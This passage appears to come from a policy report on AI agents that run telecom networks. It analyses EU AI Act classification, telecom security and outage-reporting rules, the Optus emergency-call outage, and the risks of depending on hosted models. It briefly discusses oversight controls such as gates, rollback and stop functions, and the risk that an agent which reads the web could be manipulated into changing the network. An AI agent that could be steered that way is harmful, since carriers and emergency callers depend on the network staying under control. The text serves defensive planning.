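| Correctness within a stated scope | Partly: model tests and intent reports | Draft: performance monitoring | Partly: general testing | Partly: sandbox | – | Principle |
| Willingness to report no fault | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Limited authority | Partly: access to interfaces | Draft: autonomy modes and hidden tools | Specified for AI in general | – | Design | Principle |
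| Independent checks | – | Draft: gate and signed plans | – | Partly: sandbox | Design | Principle |
| Reversibility | – | Draft: fallback, but not rollback | – | – | – | – |
| Traceability | – | Draft: audit of plans | Specified for AI in general | – | Design | Principle |
| Resistance to manipulation | – | Draft: authorisation of requests | Specified for AI in general | – | Design | Principle |
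| A responsible person | – | Draft: human confirmation and override | Specified for AI in general | – | – | Principle |

The bodies overlap most on permissions and records, where a carrier may soon have to choose between several similar designs. They have done the least on false-premise tickets and rollback, even though agents handle such tickets poorly and outages have shown that rollback is important.

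A carrier can fill these gaps in its purchase contracts. To be 95% confident that an agent reports a fault on fewer than 5% of healthy networks, the carrier would need to see it get 59 independent healthy cases right in a row, because $0.95^{59} \approx 0.05$. Claude Code, which had the lowest false-diagnosis rate in FaulT-Bench at 11%, would have about a 0.1% chance of passing. The contract could also include a rollback test, in which the vendor's system must undo a deliberately faulty change on a test network and restore service within a set time.

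## Does AI law treat a network agent as high-risk?

Most network agents are probably not high-risk under the EU's AI Act. An agent that protects emergency calls probably is, and one that changes core routing could be, because the Act's wording is broader than its draft guidance. The duties for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027.

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product, others because their use appears in a closed list, Annex III. Point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A network agent therefore falls under point 2 only if it is a safety component and the network counts as critical.

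### What makes an agent a safety component

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition in July 2026. A component can now qualify in either of two ways:

1. Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property.
2. Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

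The provider decides an AI system's intended purpose. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The second route depends on consequences, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that it can therefore capture systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

The Omnibus also excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation and a few similar purposes, but such a system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. This exception is important for network agents because carriers want them mostly for optimisation and automation.

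Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly. They directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, but the infrastructure can function without them. Examples are water-pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. Components used only for cybersecurity don't count. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot override an article.

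The recital's description of a safety component fits a fire alarm better than an agent. The more a network depends on a routing agent, the less the agent seems to fit that description, even though its failure would do more harm.

### Which networks are critical

The Act uses the definition of critical infrastructure in the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive, a 2022 EU law on protecting essential services. Infrastructure is critical if it is necessary for providing an essential service. The official list of essential services includes public communications networks and services, data centres, cloud computing and internet exchange points.

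Member states also had to identify individual companies as critical entities by 17 July 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would apply point 2 only to systems intended for use by an identified company. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at a national carrier but not at a small regional one. However, the directive's definition covers infrastructure, not companies, so a court might disagree with the guidelines.

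A vendor may not know which carriers are on the list, because a carrier does not have to disclose its status. The Commission suggests that a carrier can require compliance in the purchase contract without saying why.

### The Commission's draft

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, two months before the Omnibus became law. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, the consultation ran until 23 July and the final version was due by the end of the year. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

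For critical infrastructure, the draft considers whether the AI directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity from risks that would lead to physical harm or damage. It lists six qualifying functions: detecting dangerous situations, detecting the need for essential maintenance, preventing harm, limiting harm, mitigating its consequences, and supervising another safety system. It gives only one example of a high-risk system in digital infrastructure, the fire alarm control from recital 55. Trouble-ticket management, network optimisation and network load prediction fall outside the high-risk category.

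All six functions concern protection, so this test would rarely cover an agent that is dangerous only when it fails. Yet SRD Rechtsanwälte report that the Commission's general account of safety components recognises both routes, protective function and dangerous failure. The final guidelines need to explain how the two routes relate, particularly now that the Omnibus has written the exception for dangerous failures into an article.

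### Four agents

The table assumes that each agent works for a carrier identified as critical.

| Agent | The Act's wording | The Commission's draft | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunes antennas to save energy | Outside, unless failure would endanger people | Outside | Not high-risk |
| Diagnoses faults and only recommends | Depends on which faults it looks for | Outside if it handles trouble tickets | Usually not high-risk |
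| Changes core routing | Possibly inside, because of what failure could do | Probably outside | Uncertain |
| Protects emergency-call routing | Inside, because of its purpose | Unclear | Probably high-risk |

**The energy-saving agent** is the easiest to argue is not high-risk, because its purpose is optimisation and, if it wrongly switches off a cell, a neighbouring cell can usually provide coverage. The argument is weaker in a valley with a single base station. The draft takes backup systems into account, so a carrier could strengthen its argument by limiting the agent to areas with overlapping coverage.

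Antenna software could also fall under the Act's product rules, which cover radio equipment. Those rules apply only if, among other conditions, the product needs an outside safety assessment. The Omnibus makes antenna software less likely to be covered, since an assessment required only because of spectrum use or interference no longer counts.

**The diagnostic agent** is outside the high-risk list because improving service is not a safety function. The fact that an engineer makes the final decision doesn't matter, since under the Commission's draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose is on the list. If the agent also monitored the batteries at radio sites for signs of fire, that monitoring would probably be a safety function.

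The provider could then invoke Article 6(3), which exempts systems that pose no significant risk because, for example, they only do preparatory work. It would have to document its reasoning and register the system. The exemption would be hard to use if the diagnosis went straight to another agent with write authority, because under the draft, linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose count as one system.

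**The core-routing agent** exists to deliver traffic, so only the second way of qualifying as high-risk could apply. The AT&T outage, in which more than 25,000 emergency calls failed, is good evidence that a routing failure can endanger people. However, the draft weighs against classifying the agent as high-risk. It describes systems that carry emergency-call traffic as "not inherently responsible for triggering harmful outcomes", even if they affect availability. It also excludes AI that passively conveys traffic, but an agent that chooses routes is hardly passive.

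The draft is also stricter about roads, classing AI systems that manage traffic lights as high-risk partly because a malfunction could obstruct ambulances. A network routing failure can block the call for an ambulance, which seems no less serious.

**The emergency-call agent** might monitor the links to emergency call centres and reroute calls when a link fails. It is meant to reduce a risk to people's health, which meets the first half of the definition. The difficulty is that the draft focuses on the physical integrity of the infrastructure, while the agent protects callers rather than cables or buildings.

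Point 5(d) of Annex III separately covers AI that evaluates or classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for dispatching help. The draft excludes systems that only carry the calls from point 5(d), but they could still fall under point 2. If the agent began to rank calls by urgency when lines were full, it would probably fall under point 5(d), whether or not the carrier is a critical entity.

Customer-service agents can be high-risk for other reasons. The draft classes call-centre software as high-risk if it infers anger from a customer's voice to decide when to bring in an employee. A carrier could avoid this classification by basing the handover on what the customer says instead of how she sounds. An agent could also be high-risk if it assesses whether a person is creditworthy enough to buy a phone on instalments.

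### The arguments for a narrow and a broad reading

A narrow reading suits carriers and vendors. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* reports that the Commission resisted pressure to read the high-risk category broadly and wants it to stay proportionate, targeted and based on safety. The European Union gave a similar reason for changing the definition, saying the earlier version could make more systems high-risk than their risks justified. If any agent whose failure might block a call were high-risk, almost every agent with write authority would be. Carriers also have security duties under other EU law, including the NIS2 cybersecurity directive.

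One argument for a broad reading is the order of the new rules. Lawmakers excluded optimisation and automation, then immediately brought back systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. Bringing those systems back would achieve little if it covered only products already designed for safety. Under Recital 55, the category is also meant to prevent failures that endanger life on a large scale and disrupt society, which fits a nationwide outage better than a faulty fire alarm in one building.

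The broad reading is closer to the law's text when an agent can change routes across a whole core network, but it is much less convincing when the agent can only move traffic between two links with spare capacity. A carrier that limits an agent's authority therefore reduces both the possible damage and the chance that a court will consider the agent high-risk.

### What the provider and the carrier would have to do

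The duties are in the amended Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the changes marked.

| Duty of the provider | What it would mean for a network agent |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify foreseeable risks, including misuse, reduce them and keep reviewing them while the agent is in use |
| Logging (Article 12) | Build the agent so that it records relevant events automatically |
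| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let people monitor, override and stop the agent |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | State the agent's accuracy in its instructions, and protect it against faults and manipulation |

Article 14 requires human oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. It does not require a person to approve each action, so supervision could be enough for some changes. The people overseeing the agent must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of automation bias. Reviewers in experiments approved many dangerous requests, so awareness of this bias alone is a weak safeguard.

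They must also be able to stop the system in a safe state, which is harder for an agent than for a single machine. If an engineer stops an agent after it has changed four of ten routers, the network may be less stable than it was before the change or would be with all ten changed. A usable stop function must therefore complete the change or roll it back.

A carrier that uses another company's agent is a deployer. Article 26 requires it to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and ensure that the input data it controls are relevant to the agent's purpose. A carrier could breach that last duty by giving the agent an inventory that still lists dismantled routers. It must also keep the agent's logs for at least six months, inform affected workers and their representatives before it uses the agent, and suspend use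 if it finds a serious risk.

A carrier becomes the provider, and takes on the provider's longer list of duties, if it builds a high-risk agent itself or gives a general product a high-risk purpose. The European Commission would treat a broadly marketed product as including high-risk uses unless the provider consistently excludes them. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes such a use.

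When a carrier turns another company's system into a high-risk one, the Omnibus requires the original provider to share documentation and known failure modes and to give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly ruled out such a change. Carriers should check for such an exclusion before they buy, because without the provider's help they may be unable to complete their own assessment.

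Point 2 comes with several exemptions:

- The provider checks compliance itself, without an outside assessment body.
- It registers the system with national authorities instead of in the EU database.
- People affected by a decision have no right under the Act to an explanation of the AI's role.
- The deployer does not have to assess the effect on fundamental rights. The Commission is consulting on a template for that assessment until 15 January 2027, as Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports, but the template is for other kinds of high-risk AI.

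Some secrecy is sensible, since a public register could help an attacker. The self-assessment is harder to justify, because it lets a company deploy a high-risk agent in a core network without an independent test.

### Testing actions that nobody can list

Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before selling it or putting it into service, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. It does not require a test of every possible action, which would be hopeless for an agent that combines commands freely. With only 20 commands and ten steps, the number of possible sequences is

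$$20^{10} \approx 10^{13}$$

At one test per second, trying them all would take more than 300,000 years. A provider can instead test a sample of realistic tasks against a threshold, such as harm in fewer than one in 1,000 changes. The Act doesn't set that threshold, and technical standards offer little help so far. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, found that only one of the planned standards for high-risk AI had appeared, and it covers providers' quality management.

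A sample can also miss a rare sequence that causes an outage. The better solution is to give the agent fewer possible actions. If it has three write commands and may use them on 50 approved ports, it can take only 150 single actions, which form 22,350 ordered pairs of different actions. Software could test all of these on a digital twin, and a gate could refuse anything else. The intended purpose in the documentation should state the same limits, so that the tests cover what the provider is selling.

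Article 60 also allows trials in real conditions before sale, under a plan approved by a national authority. A trial can last six months and may be extended by another six. People must be able to reverse the AI's decisions. This requirement would rule out changes that could cut engineers off from the routers, as happened at Rogers.

Even after the sale, a change to the system requires a new assessment if the provider had not planned for it in the earlier assessment and it affects compliance or the system's purpose. Adding a tool for restarting routers could easily qualify, even if the language model stays the same.

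### When the rules apply

| High-risk systems | Original date | Present date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including point 2 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as radio equipment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original dates. The European Union postponed the duties because the standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. National authorities will supervise systems under point 2, even when one company makes both the model and the agent. The Commission's AI Office would normally oversee that combination.

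The high-risk rules do not apply to systems already in use or on sale before 2 December 2027 unless their design later changes significantly. The date that counts is that of the first unit of the same type and model, so a vendor could launch an agent in November 2027 and sell the unchanged design to another carrier two years later without having to meet the rules.

This gives vendors a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements, which is a bad incentive when language models become outdated within months. The Omnibus does not specify whether replacing the model counts as a significant change. A carrier should plan as if it does, because a new model can change an agent's decisions even when its tools and permissions stay the same.

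## Do telecom security and outage rules fit an agent?

Telecom security and outage rules mostly fit an agent because they put duties on the carrier, whatever it uses to run its network. The fit is incomplete because an agent's mistakes can be too small for the carrier to have to report, and the company that supplies the language model usually has no telecom duties of its own.

### The rules carriers already follow

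The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (NIS2, 2022) sets cybersecurity duties for essential services, which each member state writes into its own law. Article 21 requires carriers to take appropriate and proportionate measures in ten areas, including incident handling, business continuity, supply-chain security and access control. Any event that compromises the availability of a network or its data counts as an incident, whether or not it is an attack, so an agent's mistaken command can be one. Article 20 requires a carrier's directors to approve and oversee the measures, and exposes them to liability if the carrier breaches Article 21.

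Britain's Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 puts general duties on carriers, and regulations from 2022 list specific measures. A code of practice gives detailed guidance to carriers with a relevant turnover of at least £50 million. The current edition, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026), dates from 14 July and adds guidance on the risks of automation. A carrier may comply with the law without following the code, but the regulator, Ofcom, can require it to explain why, and courts must take the code into account where it is relevant.

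The most relevant US rules cover outage reports to the FCC. An FCC order of May 2026 changed reporting during disasters, for example by ending the requirement that carriers file a final report afterwards (FCC, 2026). Carriers report everyday outages through a separate system.

Australia's Emergency Call Service Determination regulates the result a carrier must achieve. The carrier must give callers access to the emergency number, Triple Zero (000), and carry their calls to the point where the emergency service takes over.

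| | What a carrier must report | First notice | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption or considerable damage | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware, then a final report within a month of that one |
| UK | A security compromise, including a loss of availability, with a significant effect on the network or service | As soon as reasonably practicable | – |
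| US | In general, an outage of at least 30 minutes that could affect 900,000 user-minutes | Within two hours of discovery | Within 72 hours and 30 days of discovery |

In the United States, companies that deliver 911 calls must also warn the affected call centres within 30 minutes of discovering an outage, according to the FCC (2024).

### The Optus outage

On 18 September 2025, routine work on a firewall at the Australian carrier Optus blocked most emergency calls in parts of the country for almost 14 hours. Optus's board commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott, a former company director. *News and Events*, from the Australian telecommunications society TelSoc, reproduces a detailed account of her findings.

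Nokia ran network operations for Optus under contract and had already upgraded 15 of 18 firewalls. The next one was a type that engineers normally upgrade without isolating it from traffic, as they had in six earlier upgrades. An Optus engineer had doubts and chose to isolate it, "to err on the side of caution". Isolation is safe only if the traffic is diverted, and Optus's request to Nokia did not clearly ask for that.

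Nokia then picked a procedure from 2022 that did not automatically include one, although a newer procedure existed. Three reviewers missed the problem. Nokia also rated the change as both urgent and "no impact", so it skipped a deeper engineering review and senior approval.

Shortly after midnight, Nokia locked the gateway. Ordinary calls quickly switched to other paths, but each emergency call needed a fresh registration, and the phone had to determine whether to try another gateway, carrier or radio technology. Optus had set the timer for these attempts to 10 seconds, compared with 150 to 600 at other carriers, to fix an earlier problem with emergency calls on some Google phones. Of 605 attempted emergency calls, 455 failed. Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) reports that the review linked two deaths to the failed calls, but Chisholm, a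 government official, gave the number as three in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*.

An alert appeared within minutes, and Nokia assumed the planned work had caused it. Another alert followed half an hour later, and Optus asked Nokia whether it was related to the firewall, but nobody investigated. Checks after the change showed call failures rising, but the engineers missed this too. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid the failures in individual states.

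From 10:13 a.m., five customers reported that they could not reach Triple Zero. Call-centre staff followed a script about immediate danger and did not pass on any of the reports. At 1:31 p.m., South Australia's ambulance service alerted Optus, which declared a major incident 20 minutes later. At 2:20 p.m., Optus told Nokia to unlock the gateway, and service returned within minutes, but Optus had taken 13 hours to learn that a repair was needed.

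Optus has since raised the timer to 600 seconds. Amended emergency-call rules, registered in April 2025, took effect on 1 November, after the outage. By February 2026, Australia had a Triple Zero Custodian to oversee the emergency service from end to end, as a review of an earlier Optus outage had recommended. In July 2026 the telecom regulator, ACMA (2026), took Optus to court over 1,005 alleged breaches of its duties to give access to emergency calls and carry them. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per breach, or about A$251 million in total, though the court could order far less.

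### An agent in the engineer's place

None of these rules puts a duty on an agent. The table shows what a carrier would have had to do if an agent had done each part of the work. Only the Australian duty applied to Optus, and the others are what European, British and American rules would require in a similar case.

| Part of the work | The carrier's duty | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to isolate the firewall | Keep emergency calls connected, whatever the purpose of the work | Australian Determination, sections 15 and 19 |
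| Choosing the procedure | Consider how to validate the agent's input, scripts and business rules | UK code |
| Rating the risk | Consider whether the task suits automation and how easily someone could undo a failed change | UK code |
| Reading the alerts | Investigate unusual activity in critical functions | UK regulations, regulation 6 |
| Checking the result | Consider how to confirm that the output is as expected | UK code |
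| Handling customers' reports | Have measures for handling incidents | NIS2, Article 21 |
| Telling the authorities | Warn 911 centres within 30 minutes, or the national authority within 24 hours | FCC rules; NIS2, Article 23 |

The review blamed the outage on a lack of "disciplined adherence to procedure". *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a post on the engineering blog Surfing Complexity, objects that the engineer followed the chosen and reviewed procedure exactly. An agent that always followed approved procedures would therefore have locked the gateway too.

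A useful agent would have compared the plan with the six earlier upgrades and asked why only this one isolated the firewall. The rules do not specifically require that comparison. They also would not have stopped an agent from repeating the engineer's harmful caution, so the better safeguard is a gate that blocks the isolation of equipment until a test emergency call succeeds over another path.

### An agent as a privileged user

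An agent with write authority fits the rules for privileged users well. The UK government's *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026) requires a carrier to authorise, time-limit and monitor every administrative access and link it to a purpose or ticket, according to its change log. This wording applies to the access rather than the person, so it covers an agent without amendment. Software can also issue an agent a new credential for each ticket and cancel it when the work ends, which would be tedious for an engineer.

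Duties written for people need more interpretation when applied to an agent. NIS2's duties include staff training and, where appropriate, multi-factor authentication. An agent has no phone to confirm a login, so a carrier might tie its credential to one server instead. Training has no real equivalent for an agent, though repeated tests on the carrier's own cases serve some of the same purpose.

Agents that only read data can also be a security risk. According to the British change log, network equipment often trusts its management interface, so someone with read-only access may find it fairly easy to gain write access. Its solution is to copy the data out of the management network and have people read the copy. A carrier should give a diagnostic agent the same kind of copy, so that the agent has no direct connection to a router.

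The code's separation rules are a bigger problem. Administrators are supposed to work from locked-down machines that cannot directly open email or other risky services, because a malicious message could otherwise give an attacker control of the network. A system that both reads the web and changes the network, as Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian does, recreates this risk. A British carrier with a similar system would have to pass only fixed fields, such as place, time and crowd size, from the task that reads the web to the task that changes the network.

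### Change control

Under the British code, automation that can affect a material part of the network is likely to be a critical function. A carrier has to consider which tasks suit automation, whether permissions follow least privilege, how easily it could roll back a failed change and how easily people could take over. Each automated process also needs a named business owner and a named operational owner.

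This list covers most of what an agent needs, but much of it is only things to consider. A carrier could consider rollback, conclude it would be difficult, and still let the agent proceed. The passage also sets no failure rate and does not require human approval for high-risk changes.

Its request to review changes to scripts and configuration should also cover edits to an agent's prompt, which change behaviour much as edits to a script do. A new version of a hosted model is harder to control, because the provider can introduce it without changing anything in the carrier's network. Carriers should therefore require a fixed model version in the contract and treat a move to another version as a separate change.

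### Records and reporting deadlines

An agent's records can make the reporting deadlines easier to meet, since the commands and times are already in one place. USTelecom, a US industry association, complains that the FCC's three-part reports divert staff from restoring service. An agent could draft the reports, provided that someone checks the figures. Optus told the government at 2:52 p.m. that the problem was over and had affected up to 10 calls, when 455 calls had failed. An agent relying on the same incomplete monitoring would have made the same error.

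Reporting deadlines in the EU run from when the carrier becomes aware of a significant incident, and in the United States from when it discovers the outage. Neither rule specifies whether an agent's detection counts as the carrier's. Under the US rule, if an agent had recognised the first Optus alert as an outage and that counted as discovery, the deadline for warning emergency call centres would have been soon after 1 a.m. If only a person's knowledge counted, it would have been about 2 p.m. A carrier should assume the earlier time, because it would struggle to explain why it had ignored its own monitoring system.

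Small errors may never reach the regulator. Suppose an agent needlessly restarts six base stations that serve 2,000 users each, and service returns after ten minutes:

$$6 \times 2{,}000 \times 10 = 120{,}000 \text{ user-minutes}$$

The outage costs customers 120,000 user-minutes, far below the usual American reporting threshold of 900,000, and it is also shorter than the 30-minute minimum. If the agent made the same mistake 100 times in a year, customers would lose 12 million user-minutes without triggering a single report. The threshold is sensible for rare accidents, but it works poorly for software that can repeat a small mistake many times.

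Ofcom has proposed new criteria for reports of security compromises, according to Technology's Legal Edge. If Ofcom revises the forms, that would be a good time to ask whether an agent proposed or made the change that caused the problem.

### Is the model's provider a regulated supplier?

Whether the rules fit depends on what the agent's provider does. A vendor that runs an agent with administrative access to a British network resembles a third-party administrator, the code's term for an outside company with privileged access. It must follow the same security principles and methods as the carrier. The carrier must be able to control and monitor that access without relying on the vendor.

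A company that only sells access to a model has no login on the routers, but it is still a supplier whose risks the carrier has to manage. The telecom duties bind the carrier. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* says that cloud companies can be both administrators of the underlying machines and suppliers of the service under the British code. The carrier remains accountable in either case.

NIS2 regulates cloud companies and managed service providers directly. A vendor that operates a carrier's network through an agent would probably count as a managed service provider. A model company might count as a cloud provider if it also offers computing capacity on demand, but its status is less clear if it offers only answers from a model. The EU's AI Act, which is separate from the telecom rules, may add duties for the provider of a high-risk agent.

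A carrier therefore needs a contract that guarantees notice of model changes, access to the records of its own requests, and help with investigations at any hour. A small carrier may not have enough bargaining power to get all of this from a large AI company.

### Who answers for the harm?

The carrier answers to the regulator. Nokia carried out the firewall work, yet ACMA took Optus to court. An AI provider would be in a similar position to Nokia. The carrier might recover money from the provider under their contract, but could not transfer to it the duty to connect emergency calls.

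Responsibility inside the company is less predictable. Optus's chairman promised financial penalties for staff and "termination in appropriate cases", according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. A company cannot dismiss an agent, so the blame may fall on the engineer who approved its last command, even if she had four minutes to review it. NIS2 makes directors responsible for overseeing the security measures. Directors also decide how many engineers are on duty and how much authority the agent gets, so they have more influence over the risk than the engineer on the night shift.

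### Guidance from cyber agencies

In December 2025, the US agency CISA, Australia's ASD and partner agencies in other countries published principles for AI in operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power switches. The agencies ask companies to justify using AI, keep people responsible and plan for safe failure, and they advise against using language models for safety decisions. The principles apply most directly to the power and cooling equipment at a carrier's sites. The advice on safety decisions is also a good reason not to let a language model alone decide whether emergency calls are working.

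ASD's July 2026 advice on limiting and halting agents applies more closely to what a network agent does. Neither publication is binding, but a regulator could use either as evidence of what a careful carrier would have done.

Britain has given the National Cyber Security Centre's machine-learning principles more legal weight by referring carriers to them in its code, which states that they "equally apply to automation". The principles remain voluntary, but a carrier that ignores them may have to explain to Ofcom how it manages the same risks.

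### When a hosted model disappears

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The letter came without warning, according to the Harvard Law Review, and Anthropic removed the models for all users. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes the order as a use of export control law to cut off access. The department first eased the block for a list of named organisations, then lifted it on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

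It could happen again. The US government completed a framework for advanced models in August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) points out in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…* that even the list of models the framework covers is unclear, so a carrier cannot easily judge which models are at risk.

Continuity rules allow a carrier to use a hosted model but require it to prepare for losing access to one. NIS2 covers both business continuity and supply-chain security, and the British code addresses how easily a carrier could return to a manual process. Britain's 2022 regulations go further, requiring appropriate and proportionate measures to ensure that a carrier could, if necessary, run its network without relying on people, equipment or stored data outside the United Kingdom. A British carrier whose fault repairs depend on a model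 in an American data centre would have trouble showing that it could do so unless it had a tested substitute.

Engineers are one possible substitute, if there are enough of them. At Alibaba's rate of 202 difficult anomalies a week, an 18-day interruption would leave them with

$$202 \times \frac{18}{7} \approx 519 \text{ cases}$$

A carrier that had cut its night shift because the agent worked well could not restaff it in one weekend. Another option is to run an open-weight model on the carrier's own servers, where a provider cannot switch it off remotely. The carrier would need to test this model separately beforehand, because results with one model do not carry over to another. Until it has done so, it should give the model read access only.

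Losing the model would be most dangerous halfway through a change. Optus's gateway stayed locked partly because Nokia had planned the isolation for one night and the upgrade for the next. An agent that isolated a firewall and then lost its model could leave the network in the same condition. The rollback timer and the emergency-call test should therefore run on ordinary software that does not need the model. A carrier can test this on a laboratory network by cutting the agent's connection to the model at each step of a change.

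### Neutral rules or special rules?

One position is that technology-neutral rules are enough. A failed emergency call does the same harm whether an engineer or an agent caused it, and an Optus outage would have breached the same Australian duties if an agent had caused it. Rules about results also go out of date more slowly than rules about a particular kind of model. The British code is close to this position because it applies general security controls to automation and lets carriers choose their products.

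The argument for special rules is that agents can fail in ways the existing rules were not designed to catch. Suppose five carriers use the same hosted model, and a new version starts to misread one vendor's alarms. Each carrier sees a few minor faults, none large enough to report, so no regulator learns that they share a cause. One person's mistake rarely affects five companies at once. Rules that bind only carriers also give the model's provider little reason to warn them.

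The neutral rules are the better foundation, but these gaps justify a few additions. Carriers should state in outage reports whether an agent was involved and which model version it used, and they should report the yearly total of smaller outages that their agents cause. Regulators could then compare agents with engineers, which public outage reports do not yet allow. Providers should also have to notify carriers before changing or withdrawing a model, although this would not have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic itself had no warning.
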